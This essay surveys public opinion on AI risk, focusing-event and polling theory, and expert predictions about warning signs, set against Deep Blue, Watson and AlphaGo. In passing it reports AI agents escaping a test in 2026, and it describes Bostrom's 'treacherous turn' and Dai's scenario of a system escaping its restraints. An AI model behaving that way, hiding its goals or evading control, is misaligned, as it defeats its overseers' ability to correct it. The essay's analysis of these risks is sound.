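# Public Opinion on AI Risk and the Events Expected to Change It: Autonomous Weapons, the Turing Test and Driverless Vehicles

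## The question, and how a change in opinion is measured

Public opinion on AI risk is what people at large believe about the danger that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes catastrophic harm, including human extinction. It is separate from opinion on everyday harms such as job loss or fraud, which people can worry about without considering extinction. For decades, people concerned about AI risk have predicted that the public will take the danger seriously once it sees a particular event. *Current Attitudes Toward AI Provide Little Data Relevant to Attitudes Toward AGI*, an online essay, makes a recent version of this prediction about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. The essay argues that people find it hard to see today's chatbots as a threat to their existence because chatbots have no persistent goals.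 It suggests that a system with its own goals and agency might change average attitudes within weeks, as the panic around COVID did.

People often suggested three developments as the event that would decisively change public opinion on AI risk. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. A machine passes the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, if a questioner exchanging typed messages with it cannot reliably tell it from a human. Driverless vehicles carry people or goods on public roads with nobody at the wheel. All three now exist in some form, so we can check how the press, the public and governments responded when they arrived. Some writers, however, expected that no event would serve as a "fire alarm", a signal that makes it socially acceptable to act on a danger because everyone knows that everyone else has seen it.

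### Events, attention and policy

When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, the match was a capability demonstration. It showed that AI could do something new, and it hurt nobody. A driverless car hitting a pedestrian is an accident, in which an AI system does harm through error. A warning shot is a limited incident in which AI acts against its developers' intentions and which suggests that worse could follow, as when AI agents escaped a test in July 2026. Autonomous weapons do not fit easily into these categories, because a weapon that kills the target it was built to find has neither made an error nor acted against its developers' intentions.

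An event may also raise an issue's salience, which is how much it occupies people's minds, change what people think of the issue, or change what governments do about it. One of these effects occurs without the others more often than the predictions imply. School shootings in the United States get public attention and a place on the political agenda but do not often lead to new policy, as DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) point out in *During Disaster*. On an issue that divides people so sharply, each side heavily promotes its own account of the problem to keep the other side's off the agenda. By contrast, the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

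Political scientists call such occurrences focusing events. John Kingdon coined the term in 1984 and used it loosely, for a disaster, a symbol that catches on, or even a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster*, a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, defined the term in a way that researchers could measure. By that definition, which DeLeo and colleagues reproduce, a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It harms a definable place or community, or reveals possible future harm to one, and policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.

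Because the classic definition includes events that reveal possible future harm, it covers a warning shot that injures nobody. But it also requires suddenness, which excludes many events. DeLeo and colleagues concluded that even COVID-19 did not meet the definition, since it was neither sudden nor a surprise to experts, although it had a profound effect on the agendas of Congress and the press. A technology that improves a little every month has the same difficulty meeting the definition.

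Birkland says "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much effect an event will have; his own work looked for effects over the following two years. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019), a later conference paper, adds that an event does not guarantee policy change. An event can break a deadlock or speed up something already under way, but it does not create new policies by itself.

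*Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) summarizes Kingdon's larger theory of what else policy change needs. Kingdon described three streams that run more or less independently: problems that compete for attention, solutions that specialists work on for years, and politics, meaning who holds office and what they take the national mood to be. Policy changes when the three meet during a brief "window of opportunity", and most windows close before anyone can use them. Attention shifts faster than anyone can draft a workable law, so successful advocates have the law ready and wait for a problem to attach it to. Kingdon also thought that a major event may not hold attention unless it reinforces a worry "already in the back of people's minds". The theory is less able to explain long periods without policy change. For these, Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption*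 (2026) uses the idea of a policy monopoly, a stable arrangement that controls both how people define an issue and who gets a hearing on it.

Public attention to a problem fades even when the problem remains. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. First, a bad condition alarms some experts but not the public. Second comes "alarmed discovery", often after dramatic events, when the public becomes concerned and is very confident that somebody can fix the problem soon. Third, people gradually realize what a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from the arrangements behind the problem. Fourth, interest declines as some people grow discouraged, some feel threatened by the subject and others get bored. Fifth, the issue receives little attention apart from occasional revivals of interest, though programs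 set up during the excitement usually survive. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), a test of the theory, found that organizational activity peaked during or immediately after the height of public concern.

Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle. These tend to hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and lack intrinsic excitement. AI risk fits this description only in part. Hardly anyone has suffered from it yet, and many people like the products, so interest should fade quickly. But a catastrophe would hurt more than a minority, and film-makers have long found the subject exciting. Attention to most public issues spikes and then drops, so the same pattern after an AI-related event would not show that people had considered the danger and rejected it.

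### How to tell whether opinion has changed

Attention is the easiest thing to measure because it leaves records that can be counted. DeLeo and colleagues counted, quarter by quarter, *New York Times* stories with the names of diseases in their headlines or opening paragraphs, and entries in the *Congressional Record*. The public's attention can be measured in a similar way with search data. Google Trends, the usual source, plots searches for a term relative to their peak in the chosen period, so it shows clearly when interest surged but not how many searches there were. Neither kind of count shows what people think, since someone who searches for "killer robots" may be frightened, amused or writing a school essay.

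Polls measure opinion, but to measure a change in opinion, pollsters have to ask the same question in the same words at different dates. Max Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five American surveys and shows how much the wording can matter. Pew Research Center offered a middle answer between excitement and concern about AI; 37% chose it, and only 9% were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 34% chose good. Treating the 9% and the 34% as a trend would suggest a large swing in opinion that never took place. Pew's series has a smaller flaw. The 2021 question began with a short definition and used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs", while later versions say "artificial intelligence (AI)". The answer options stayed the same and Pew reports a single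 trend, but some of the change since 2021 could come from the wording.

Who answers a poll matters at least as much. In a probability sample, the pollster picks people at random, for instance by mailing randomly selected addresses, so that everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Anyone can join an opt-in online panel. Roser excluded opt-in polls because in one of them a fifth of young American adults called the Holocaust a myth, while Pew got 3% when it put the same question to its own randomly recruited panel. An error of that size would be larger than most of the shifts in opinion attributed to AI events. An opt-in panel may still be of some use for following a trend if the same sort of people keep joining it, but the pollster has to assume this and cannot calculate it. According to the American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Margin of Sampling Error* (2023),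 the margin of error applies only to probability-based surveys.

That margin is the range within which chance alone could move a result, and for a change between two polls it is wider than for either poll alone. Charles Franklin (2002), in *The 'Margin of Error' for Differences in Polls*, gives the formula for two independent random samples, at the usual 95% level of confidence:

margin = 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

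Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares giving a certain answer in the first and second polls, written as decimals, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people interviewed. In an invented example, 40% of 1,000 people call AI a serious danger to humanity in March. An AI system causes an accident in April, and in May 44% of another 1,000 people say the same. The 4-point rise is larger than each poll's own margin of about 3 points, but the margin for the difference between the polls is 1.96 × √(0.00024 + 0.000246), or about 4.3 points, so the rise is slightly too small to count as a change. With 2,000 people in each poll, that margin would shrink to about 3.1 points, and the same rise would count.

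Real polls have somewhat larger margins of error than this, because pollsters weight their samples to match the population, and weighting adds noise. ABC News' *Sampling Error* (2008) puts the average "design effect" of six of the network's polls at 1.42. The margin grows by the square root of that number, which would raise the margin in the invented example from 4.3 points to just over 5. Two polls are weak evidence in any case. Pew Research Center advises readers to look for change that continues in the same direction across several polls, which can be good evidence of a trend even when each step is within the margin.

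Even if the rise exceeds the margin of error, the accident may not have caused it. Concern may have been climbing all year, in which case any two dates would show an increase. Another event in the same weeks may have raised concern, and in AI there usually is one. The accident may also change who agrees to be interviewed, if worried people become more willing to talk. Several surveys from before the event help with the first problem because they show how opinion was already changing. A survey already under way when the news breaks is better still, because people interviewed the day before can be compared with those interviewed the day after. Experimenters can go further and decide at random who reads about an event, but they are then studying the effect of a news story in a questionnaire, not of the event itself.

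### Two baselines from before ChatGPT

OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 brought AI to the attention of a mass public. Measuring how that release or any later event changed opinion requires knowing what people thought beforehand, and two studies provide much of that information.

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) covers a longer period. Hardly any polls on AI go back to the 1980s, so it uses the *New York Times* as a stand-in for public opinion. Fast and Horvitz searched more than 3 million articles published between January 1986 and May 2016 for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and found over 8,000 that dealt with AI. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated it from pessimistic to optimistic, and marked whether it expressed any of a list of hopes and fears.

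Coverage of AI fell with the "AI winter" that began in 1987, when the industry failed to deliver what it had promised. Coverage reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period, and both kinds multiplied after 2009. But the share of AI articles that mentioned humans losing control of AI more than tripled from its 1980s level.

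That last finding rests on only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years. Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph if even one worker marked it. When they checked this rule on a different fear, military uses of AI, about one in five of the paragraphs it counted were false positives. Their definition of losing control also included "Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios", so some of the growth may come from writing about films. They found a similar rise in Reddit comments from 2010 to 2015, which makes it less likely that the trend was limited to one newspaper.

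Fast and Horvitz call the cause of the surge in coverage "unclear". It followed a revival of neural networks, the technique behind most current AI, and a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar in California where scientists had discussed AI's long-term future, but thirty years of data were not enough to tell which of the two was responsible. Their explanation does not include autonomous weapons, the Turing test or driverless vehicles, although "driverless vehicles" did become one of the keywords most closely tied to AI coverage after 2010.

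For *Artificial Intelligence*, Baobao Zhang and Dafoe (2019) had the polling firm YouGov survey 2,000 American adults between June 6 and 14, 2018. YouGov draws on an opt-in panel. According to the research group AI Impacts, it collected 2,387 responses and matched them down to 2,000. The resulting sample resembles the adult population on the characteristics used for matching, but it is not a probability sample and would not have met Roser's standard.

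Respondents first read a short definition of AI and five examples of its use, drawn at random from a list that included translation and the diagnosis of disease. When then asked about developing AI, 41% supported it, 22% opposed it, 28% took neither side and 10% did not know. The harmless examples may have raised support a little. On another question, about eight in ten agreed that the technology needs careful management, whether the wording was "AI", "robots" or both.

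To see how AI compared with other dangers, Zhang and Dafoe had each person rate five of 15 global risks. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* has the full scores. On average, respondents put the chance of harmful consequences from AI within ten years at 45%, level with synthetic biology at the bottom of the list and far below natural disasters (69%) and cyber attacks (68%). They scored AI's impact at 2.29 out of 4. Only the failure to address climate change scored lower, at 2.25, and weapons of mass destruction scored highest, at 3.04. The ranking is more informative than the percentages, which deserve little trust because together they imply that about eight global calamities would strike within a decade.

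Although their other answers suggest little concern about AI, about a third of the Americans surveyed in 2018 expected a bad outcome from "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. Of those surveyed, 12% expected the outcome to be extremely bad, possibly human extinction, and another 22% expected it to be bad on balance, while 26% expected it to be good. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people may have feared advanced AI but expected the harm to be more than ten years away. If so, the worry existed before ChatGPT but was seldom on people's minds, and an event could have made it more pressing without changing how dangerous anyone thought AI was.

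However, a machine that did something new could still fail to impress the public. Most of the respondents who saw the term "AI" did not think that Google Search, Google Translate or Netflix recommendations used it. Inattention or unfamiliarity could explain this. Zhang and Dafoe also suggest the "AI effect", the habit of no longer counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it.

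## What was predicted before the events came

People who wrote about how the world would react to advanced AI disagreed about whether anyone would recognize the danger in time and whether recognizing it would lead to action. Most were thinking more about researchers and governments than about the public. Several also addressed whether people would notice that human-level AI was close, which is a narrower question than AI risk. Someone can believe that it is close and still expect it to go well, so a poll showing little fear does not by itself refute a prediction that people would see the technology coming.

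### People will see it coming

*Elites and AI* (Muehlhauser, 2013) collected opinions on whether the world's elites would handle the creation of advanced AI well. At the time, Luke Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. His own answer was "probably not", and he warned that the collection contained only quotations he and two interns had happened to find.

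The most detailed optimistic view in it came from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In his main scenario, it becomes fairly clear, perhaps years ahead, that AI able to compete with humans in every area is coming. Researchers then move to more relevant work, and governments start to worry about safety and the effects on society. Christiano also expected the difficulty of controlling AI to grow in small steps. Before developers faced a hard control problem, they would already have faced a slightly easier one, where failure did slightly less harm. An AI system that does not do what its owner wants is a bad product, so companies would have about as much reason to improve control as to improve capability.

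All of this depends on small failures resembling the large ones. If an AI behaved well only because it was still too weak to gain anything by misbehaving, developers would have no easier cases to practice on. Christiano did not treat success as certain and listed what could go wrong in the same document.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer, also expected elites to notice the danger, but late. Dai thought that even with steady progress and apparent success in controlling AI, some system would eventually become intelligent enough to escape its restraints. Before that there might be a "last-minute scramble" to slow research down and find better methods of control, probably too late to make a difference. Christiano and Dai could therefore agree on almost everything the news would report, such as worried ministers and new money for safety research. They disagreed about how much time would be left when these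 things happened, which the news coverage would not show.

The economist James Miller, whom Muehlhauser also quotes, thought that understanding what was at stake could make things worse. Suppose the United States and China both realized that the first country with an obedient superhuman AI could shut down its rival's project. Each would have a reason to hurry, whatever the other did, even if both knew that haste made a catastrophe more likely. Robin Hanson, also an economist, dismissed Miller's assumptions as extreme without explaining why. Anna Salamon of MIRI was more hopeful about cooperation, because nobody benefits from an AI that kills everyone.

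### Particular signs will give warning

In February 2020, Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist skeptical of AI risk, published an article in *MIT Technology Review* listing signs that would show human-level AI was approaching. He called them canaries, after the birds coal miners used to detect bad air. An online reply, *Response to Oren Etzioni*, reprints the whole article with a critic's objections between the paragraphs.

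The first of Etzioni's "canaries", or warning signs, was an AI that formulates its own learning problems. A teenager who wants to drive decides to take lessons, notices when they have parked at the wrong angle and uses the instructor's advice, but human engineers had to do all the equivalent work for a machine. Driverless cars were another, but only once they drove as well as people, including in unusual situations such as someone crossing the street in a wheelchair. He also listed AI doctors that could interview patients and consult colleagues, not just read scans.

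The last canary was a limited version of the Turing test, in which an AI holds a substantive conversation on a rich topic. Etzioni had told Amazon's voice assistant Alexa that a trophy did not fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa could not answer, which would have required working out that "it" meant the trophy. Researchers call this kind of puzzle a Winograd schema.

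Etzioni left out victories at games because human engineers had framed the problem and designed the solution. He also left out the full Turing test, reasoning that a machine able to pass it would already be a human-level AI. Englander (2020), in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, summarized this as meaning it would be "too late" by then, which is a stronger claim than Etzioni made.

Etzioni concluded that until a canary collapsed, talk of superintelligence was a distraction from problems such as unemployment and discriminatory credit scoring. Once one did, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. This is the weakest step in his argument, because he had chosen signs that human-level AI was getting close. As *Response to Oren Etzioni* objected, that leaves little reason to expect plenty of time afterwards. It compared the plan to funding disease control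 only after a local epidemic has begun. A commenter on Englander's summary imagined a student who gets an assignment in August, due in March, and decides to start when it snows, which is a rough sign that the deadline is nearer but doesn't get any of the work done.

Participants in the same discussion disagreed about what driverless cars would show. Englander thought nobody could put them on the roads without first solving a limited version of AI safety. One commenter replied that driving has clear goals, so a car's failure to recognize an object in the snow has little to do with giving AI the right values. Another suggested that a company might succeed mostly by collecting more data and developing tricks that work only for driving. In that case, the cars' arrival would reveal little about AI in general, and people would be right not to change their minds because of it.

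Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a more systematic method for choosing warning signs and tried it on two examples, progress toward high-level machine intelligence and AI that could undermine democracy. Better signs would answer some of the objections to Etzioni's list, but they would still help only if people acted on them.

### No sign will serve as a fire alarm

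Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, argued in 2017 that people would not act on any sign that came before AGI itself. He started from an experiment in Latane and Darley's *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke came into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors instructed to stay calm. In five of eight groups of three ordinary students, nobody reported it, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

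The students were much less likely to report the smoke when they were in a group. If each of three students had independently had a 75% chance of reporting it, all three would have stayed silent in only one group out of 64 (0.25³). In the experiment, all three stayed silent in five groups out of eight.

Yudkowsky's explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Each person hides their worry so as not to look panicky, sees others who look calm for the same reason, and concludes that nothing is wrong. A fire alarm ends this because everyone knows the others have heard it too. Most alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming under a door. People leave the building anyway, he argued, because they know they will not look foolish for responding to an alarm.

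He thought people were in the same position with AI. They saw signs of progress, held back for fear of embarrassment, and mistook that fear for uncertainty about the evidence. An event would have to be beyond dispute to remove the fear, and he gave several reasons why none would be. One was that the impressive tasks machines master first tend to be the ones that turn out to be easier than anyone thought. A skeptic can therefore always reply that we have learned something about the task and little about AI, and will sometimes be right.

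Even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a self-sustaining chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Leading AI researchers had said they would believe AGI was near when they could see how to build it, or when their own work stopped feeling difficult, but Yudkowsky pointed out that AGI would be almost finished by then.

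He also described a conference panel whose members had been agreeing that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively named unloading a dishwasher without breaking the dishes and scoring 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas.

Yudkowsky predicted that, before AGI existed, there would be no unmistakable sign that let people act without worrying that they were too early. He allowed that shortly before the end it might become acceptable to say that AGI was 10 or 15 years away. If the public panicked, he expected a Hollywood film to set it off and the panic to be about fairly trivial dangers. His prediction is hard to refute because even if polls showed a large rise in concern, he could still point to the respected scientists who called it silly.

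Katja Grace (2021), of AI Impacts, replied that alarms do not work this way even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by actors stayed in their seats despite a ringing smoke alarm. A 1979 fire at a Woolworths in Manchester killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals even though they could smell smoke and hear the alarm. In another filmed test, people waited for instructions while the alarm rang but left quickly when someone in a vest told them to. Grace suspects that alarms work mostly by waking people up, or because a school or employer will make trouble for anyone who stays.

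Embarrassment may not explain the original result either. In an earlier experiment by Latane and Darley, people heard what sounded like someone having a seizure in another room. They were slower to help if they believed others could hear it too, even though nobody could see what they did. Most of the students who ignored the smoke said they had taken it for something harmless, such as steam. Two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly.

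The podcast Skeptoid quotes a later study of video recordings of real aggressive conflicts in several countries, which found that bystanders usually step in and that somebody is more likely to help in a busier place. However, a fight is much easier to recognize than smoke from a vent, and AI risk has so far been hard to recognize, like the smoke.

Grace mainly replies that people often act without an alarm. A few scientists worried about the ozone layer and investigated. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences found strong support for their hypothesis, and bans on the chemicals responsible followed. A few biologists worried about experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, and concern spread until the field held a conference on the risks, over the objections of some colleagues. Concern about climate change and COVID also grew without a moment when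 everyone agreed. In Grace's account, someone speaks up early and puts up with the embarrassment, which makes speaking up a little easier for the next person. On this view, a public warning from Stephen Hawking may have more effect than a technical milestone, because a respected person has taken responsibility for the judgment. Grace also suggested building an alarm by agreeing in advance on measurable thresholds and on what to do when AI reaches them.

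People may still act too late. Grace took no position on whether an AI fire alarm would ever come, and suspected that coordinated action on AI would come too late. Ozone and recombinant DNA were also fairly easy cases, since relatively few companies or laboratories had to change what they did. Grace still thinks concern will grow as evidence and conversation accumulate, while Yudkowsky expected people to remain in much the same state of doubt until very near the end.

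### People will draw the wrong lesson

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how accidents could leave people less worried about AI risk. In his scenario, a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic and a military drone fires on civilians. Investigators trace both incidents to errors of judgment by the AI. Some people demand regulation, while others want smarter systems that would make fewer mistakes. A growing industry builds those systems, and accidents become rarer. After years in which predictions of disaster have proved wrong, people conclude that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is, and the statistics support them.

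It is sensible to conclude that trucks and drones become safer as they become more competent, because a truck that misjudges the road does harm through lack of competence. Bostrom was worried about an AI whose goals differ from those its developers intended. If it is intelligent enough to realize that they would shut it down or alter it, it has a reason to behave well until they can no longer stop it. He called the moment when it stops cooperating the "treacherous turn". Until then, a more intelligent system might have a better safety record than a less intelligent one, but that record would not be evidence that its goals were good.

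Bostrom offered this prediction as an illustration and had no data on how the public would respond. It could fail if driverless vehicles don't become safer, if people don't believe the figures, or if they trust the vehicles but not other kinds of AI. It is still the most useful of the predictions to test, because it deals directly with driverless vehicles and autonomous weapons and specifies which way opinion will move. It also conflicts with Etzioni's view that a car that drives as well as a person should alarm us, since Bostrom expected such a car to be reassuring.

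### Even a warning shot will change little

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, argued from the response to COVID that a warning shot probably wouldn't get governments to act (*Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, 2022). Many people still hope that it would, even if they accept that accidents teach little. In early 2021 Soares had been advising people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, to do everything they could to improve government policy on biological risks. He saw this work as a practice run for AI.

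Soares's main test was gain-of-function research, in which scientists give viruses new abilities, such as spreading more easily. Restricting it ought to be far easier than restricting AI. Public money often pays for it, so no large industry would fight to protect it, and a pandemic had just killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. AI companies have enormous financial reasons to continue, and the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe is more abstract. Yet by 2022, he wrote, advocates had achieved "approximately nothing". No global ban was in sight and the US government was still funding the research. He concluded that governments that fail to restrict gain-of-function research will probably fail to restrict AI too.

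Soares considered the view that AI might need only modest help from governments, but said he did not really understand it. He had some sympathy for a second idea, that the advisers who understood pandemics might have been too junior in 2021 and would have more influence in a later crisis. But he asked why anyone expected the voices of reason to be so much more effective in 2041.

Commenters on the essay disputed how much one case can show. One listed threats that governments had taken seriously, sometimes before any harm occurred: terrorism after 9/11, the Y2K bug, asteroids, and the weapons left over from the Soviet Union, which the Nunn-Lugar program helped to secure. This commenter thought a response was more likely when decision-makers felt personally at risk, had ready-made options and faced a sudden harm. A defender of Soares answered that AGI is a harder problem than any of these,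 so governments would have to do better than they ever had. Another commenter said that campaigners normally allow six to ten years for major legislation, and Soares was writing less than three years after the pandemic began. Someone else pointed out that AI companies might slow down after a warning shot even if no law changed.

Gain-of-function research is a weaker test than Soares suggests. Nobody had established that COVID came from a laboratory, so a ban would have addressed a cause that many people did not accept. A better example for his case, raised in the comments, is that Congress dropped the $30 billion for pandemic preparedness originally included in President Biden's Build Back Better plan. That money would have been useful wherever the virus came from.

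The launch of Sputnik is the strongest counter-example. It was a capability demonstration, in which the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite into orbit on October 4, 1957. Americans had been vaguely aware of the Soviet atomic and hydrogen bombs, and of a long-range missile test that August, but these had made little impression. Rear Admiral Rawson Bennett called the satellite "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch", but much of the public wondered what would stop the Soviets from launching nuclear warheads. Within a year Congress had passed the National Defense Education Act, which put large sums into schools and universities. By 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, was three times its level before the launch.

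The solution existed before the event, as Kingdon's theory would predict. Vannevar Bush, who ran American military research during the Second World War, had called for the foundation and proposed an initial budget of $33.5 million. In its first full year it got $3.5 million. Sputnik also fitted Americans' existing fear of a particular rival. The response matters to anyone hoping that an AI event will work the same way, because the United States tried to build better rockets rather than becoming more cautious about them. Miller feared that governments would react to advanced AI in roughly the same way.

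### What each prediction implies

The predictions imply different things about the press, the public and governments:

- Christiano's scenario implies that researchers and governments take up safety years before human-level AI arrives, and that early failures lead to better methods of control.
- If Dai is right, similar efforts begin so late that they no longer affect the outcome.
- Etzioni's argument requires experts to change their minds when cars drive as well as people or machines hold serious conversations, with years left to prepare.
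- On Yudkowsky's view, prominent experts go on disagreeing after every milestone, and calling for action remains embarrassing. Grace's view implies a gradual rise in concern over many events, with no single turning point.
- Bostrom's scenario predicts that people worry less about AI in general as driverless vehicles and military systems make fewer mistakes.
- Soares would expect a warning shot to get attention without leading to the restrictions that would matter most. A repeat of Sputnik would bring large and rapid changes in policy, but mainly to speed AI up.

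## Early computers, and the chess and Go matches

### The "electronic brain"

Newspapers were printing fears of human extinction before computers could do much more than arithmetic. In October 1946, papers around the world reported a speech about an "electronic brain" by Viscount Mountbatten, a British admiral. He said engineers were designing machines capable of choice and judgment, which might even play "a rather mediocre game of chess". Oxford University Press' *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* collects what journalists wrote over the next few years. Some warned that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control", or that humans could die out as "victims of their own brain products". Others expected people to lose their jobs or become "moronic button-pushers". When a pilot model of Turing's ACE computer went on public display, the press found it "pretty nearly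 as frightening as the atom bomb".

Other coverage was admiring. Maurice Wilkes predicted that his EDSAC computer might solve philosophical problems too complicated for the human mind. A *Telegraph* story of January 1950, quoted in Cook's *A Basic Lack of Understanding* (2018), was headlined "ACE MAY BE FASTEST BRAIN" and was about the machine's speed at mathematics. Turing made fun of both camps. He wrote that even if we could stop hostile machines by "turning off the power at strategic moments", we would feel greatly humbled, and that pigs or rats might supersede us too. The Oxford University Press article treats this as satire, but it could also be a real worry expressed lightly.

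We know what journalists wrote, but not how many readers believed it. Still, the stories show that people could imagine that machines might replace us without having seen a capable one. Later events could make this existing idea more prominent.

### Deep Blue and Watson

Deep Blue first beat Kasparov in a game on February 10, 1996, and the *New York Times* put the story on page A32. The Time article *Kasparov* joked that the end of civilization had been announced on the back pages. Kasparov went on to win that match. In the rematch in New York in May 1997, he won the first game. About 35 moves into the second, he set a trap, but the computer avoided it with a quieter, shrewder move. Three draws followed, and on May 11 Kasparov collapsed in the sixth game and lost the match 3½ to 2½.

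This time the match was front-page news. In television coverage included in a Retro Report documentary, CBS called the result "a blow against humanity", and ABC said it raised "old fears of superhuman machines crushing the human spirit". "When I see something that is beyond my understanding, I'm afraid," Kasparov said. Prospect's *The next move* quotes his remark and argues that the computer deserved human attributes no more than a chainsaw does. Some of the drama was also good publicity for IBM. Bory (2019), in *Deep new*, found that broadcasters and IBM presented the match as a struggle between humankind and an obscure, humanlike opponent.

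The columnist Charles Krauthammer called his essay on the match *Be Afraid* (1997). As *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) recounts, he dismissed the computer's play in the first game as mere calculation but saw brilliance and creativity in the second. He imagined machines that might one day surpass us in logic and have free will but lack the feelings that make people humane. He thought general intelligence might take decades more, though, and self-awareness and an autonomous will perhaps a few centuries after that. A reader could finish the essay frightened of advanced AI and still see no reason to act. Zhang and Dafoe suspected that the Americans surveyed in 2018 felt much the same way.

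AI researchers mostly played down the result. Patrick Winston of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Retro Report that Deep Blue processed information "much like a bulldozer processes gravel". John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, called the match "a major sporting event" in his review *AI as Sport* (1997). He was disappointed that the machine had won through computing power rather than an understanding of chess, and he thought the fixation on tournaments had held back the science. Even Deep Blue's developers were very reluctant to talk about AI being superior to humans, according to *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019).

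Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov in 1997 did not start a lasting rise in attention to AI. Fast and Horvitz found that "chess" was among the keywords most closely tied to AI stories in the late 1990s, but the steep increase in the *New York Times*' coverage of AI began only in late 2009. In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in *Wired* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi recalls in *Artificial Intelligence: Past and Future* that Joy's article was mostly ignored, which suggests that Deep Blue had not left the public worried.

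In February 2011 another IBM system, Watson, beat the two most successful champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* The show's questions are full of wordplay, so answering them looked closer to ordinary human thinking than playing chess did. The reaction was familiar. The philosopher John Searle said that Watson was an ingenious program but could not think, and Last (2011), in *Watson. HAL. A.I*, recommended Krauthammer's old essay to new readers. Press coverage of AI was already increasing by then, so Watson cannot have started the increase.

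### The AI effect

After Deep Blue won, most commentators agreed that playing chess does not require intelligence, since a simple search algorithm and a huge database had been enough to win. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) gives this as an example of the AI effect. Once engineers can explain how a machine does a task, it looks like ordinary computing. McCarthy complained that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." If this happens every time, no capability demonstration can convince the public that advanced AI is close, because people will stop seeing each task as evidence of intelligence once a machine can do it.

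But people sometimes had good reason to move the standard. Chess seemed a good test of general intelligence because a person needs foresight and judgment to play it well, and can use both elsewhere. That reasoning holds only if there is no other way to play well, and Deep Blue used one. It examined 200 million positions a second and looked up openings and endgames in a database, which would not have helped it hold a conversation or cross a room. Once people understood this, they were right to stop treating a win at chess as evidence of general intelligence. The logician Selmer Bringsjord made a stronger claim in a 1998 article, "Chess Is Too Easy", which The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue* summarizes. He expected computers to beat grandmasters regularly one day but never to match their creators' intellect.

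Unlike Searle's objection, Winston's depends on what machines can do. Winston complained that Deep Blue did one narrow thing, so a single system that did many different things well would answer his objection. Searle complained that Watson "doesn't know it won", which someone could say about any program, however capable. His complaint also has little bearing on AI risk, since Watson could win without knowing that it was winning.

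People can be right to move the standard for intelligence after an event and still overlook what it shows about the speed of progress. After Kasparov's victory in 1996, Drew McDermott told his introductory AI class that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best humans. His forecast failed within about a year. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), written just after the rematch, McDermott admitted he had been wrong and noted how many people were rushing to say that the result had no bearing on AI's future.

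Something similar happened with Go, a board game with more possible sequences of moves than atoms in the universe. A few months before a computer beat one of the world's best players in 2016, most AI researchers would have said this was about a decade away. In an interview for *AlphaGo and AI Fears* (Conn, 2016), Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, explained that they had assumed a program would need a new technique for dividing the board into parts, as human players do. Instead, the winning program combined methods that had existed for years and ran them with more computing power. Russell concluded that the techniques "may be more powerful than we thought", a lesson people would have missed if they heard only that the program was not really intelligent.

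### AlphaGo and South Korea

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in Seoul. Tens of millions of people watched live in China, according to Google, and sales of Go boards jumped in South Korea. The South Korean press ran headlines such as "The 'Horrifying Evolution' of Artificial Intelligence". South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* recalls that after one of Lee's defeats, a newspaper's Go correspondent described a gloomy night on which many people drank alcohol. A columnist in The Korea Times (2016) thought many Koreans were also flattered that one of their own was representing humanity.

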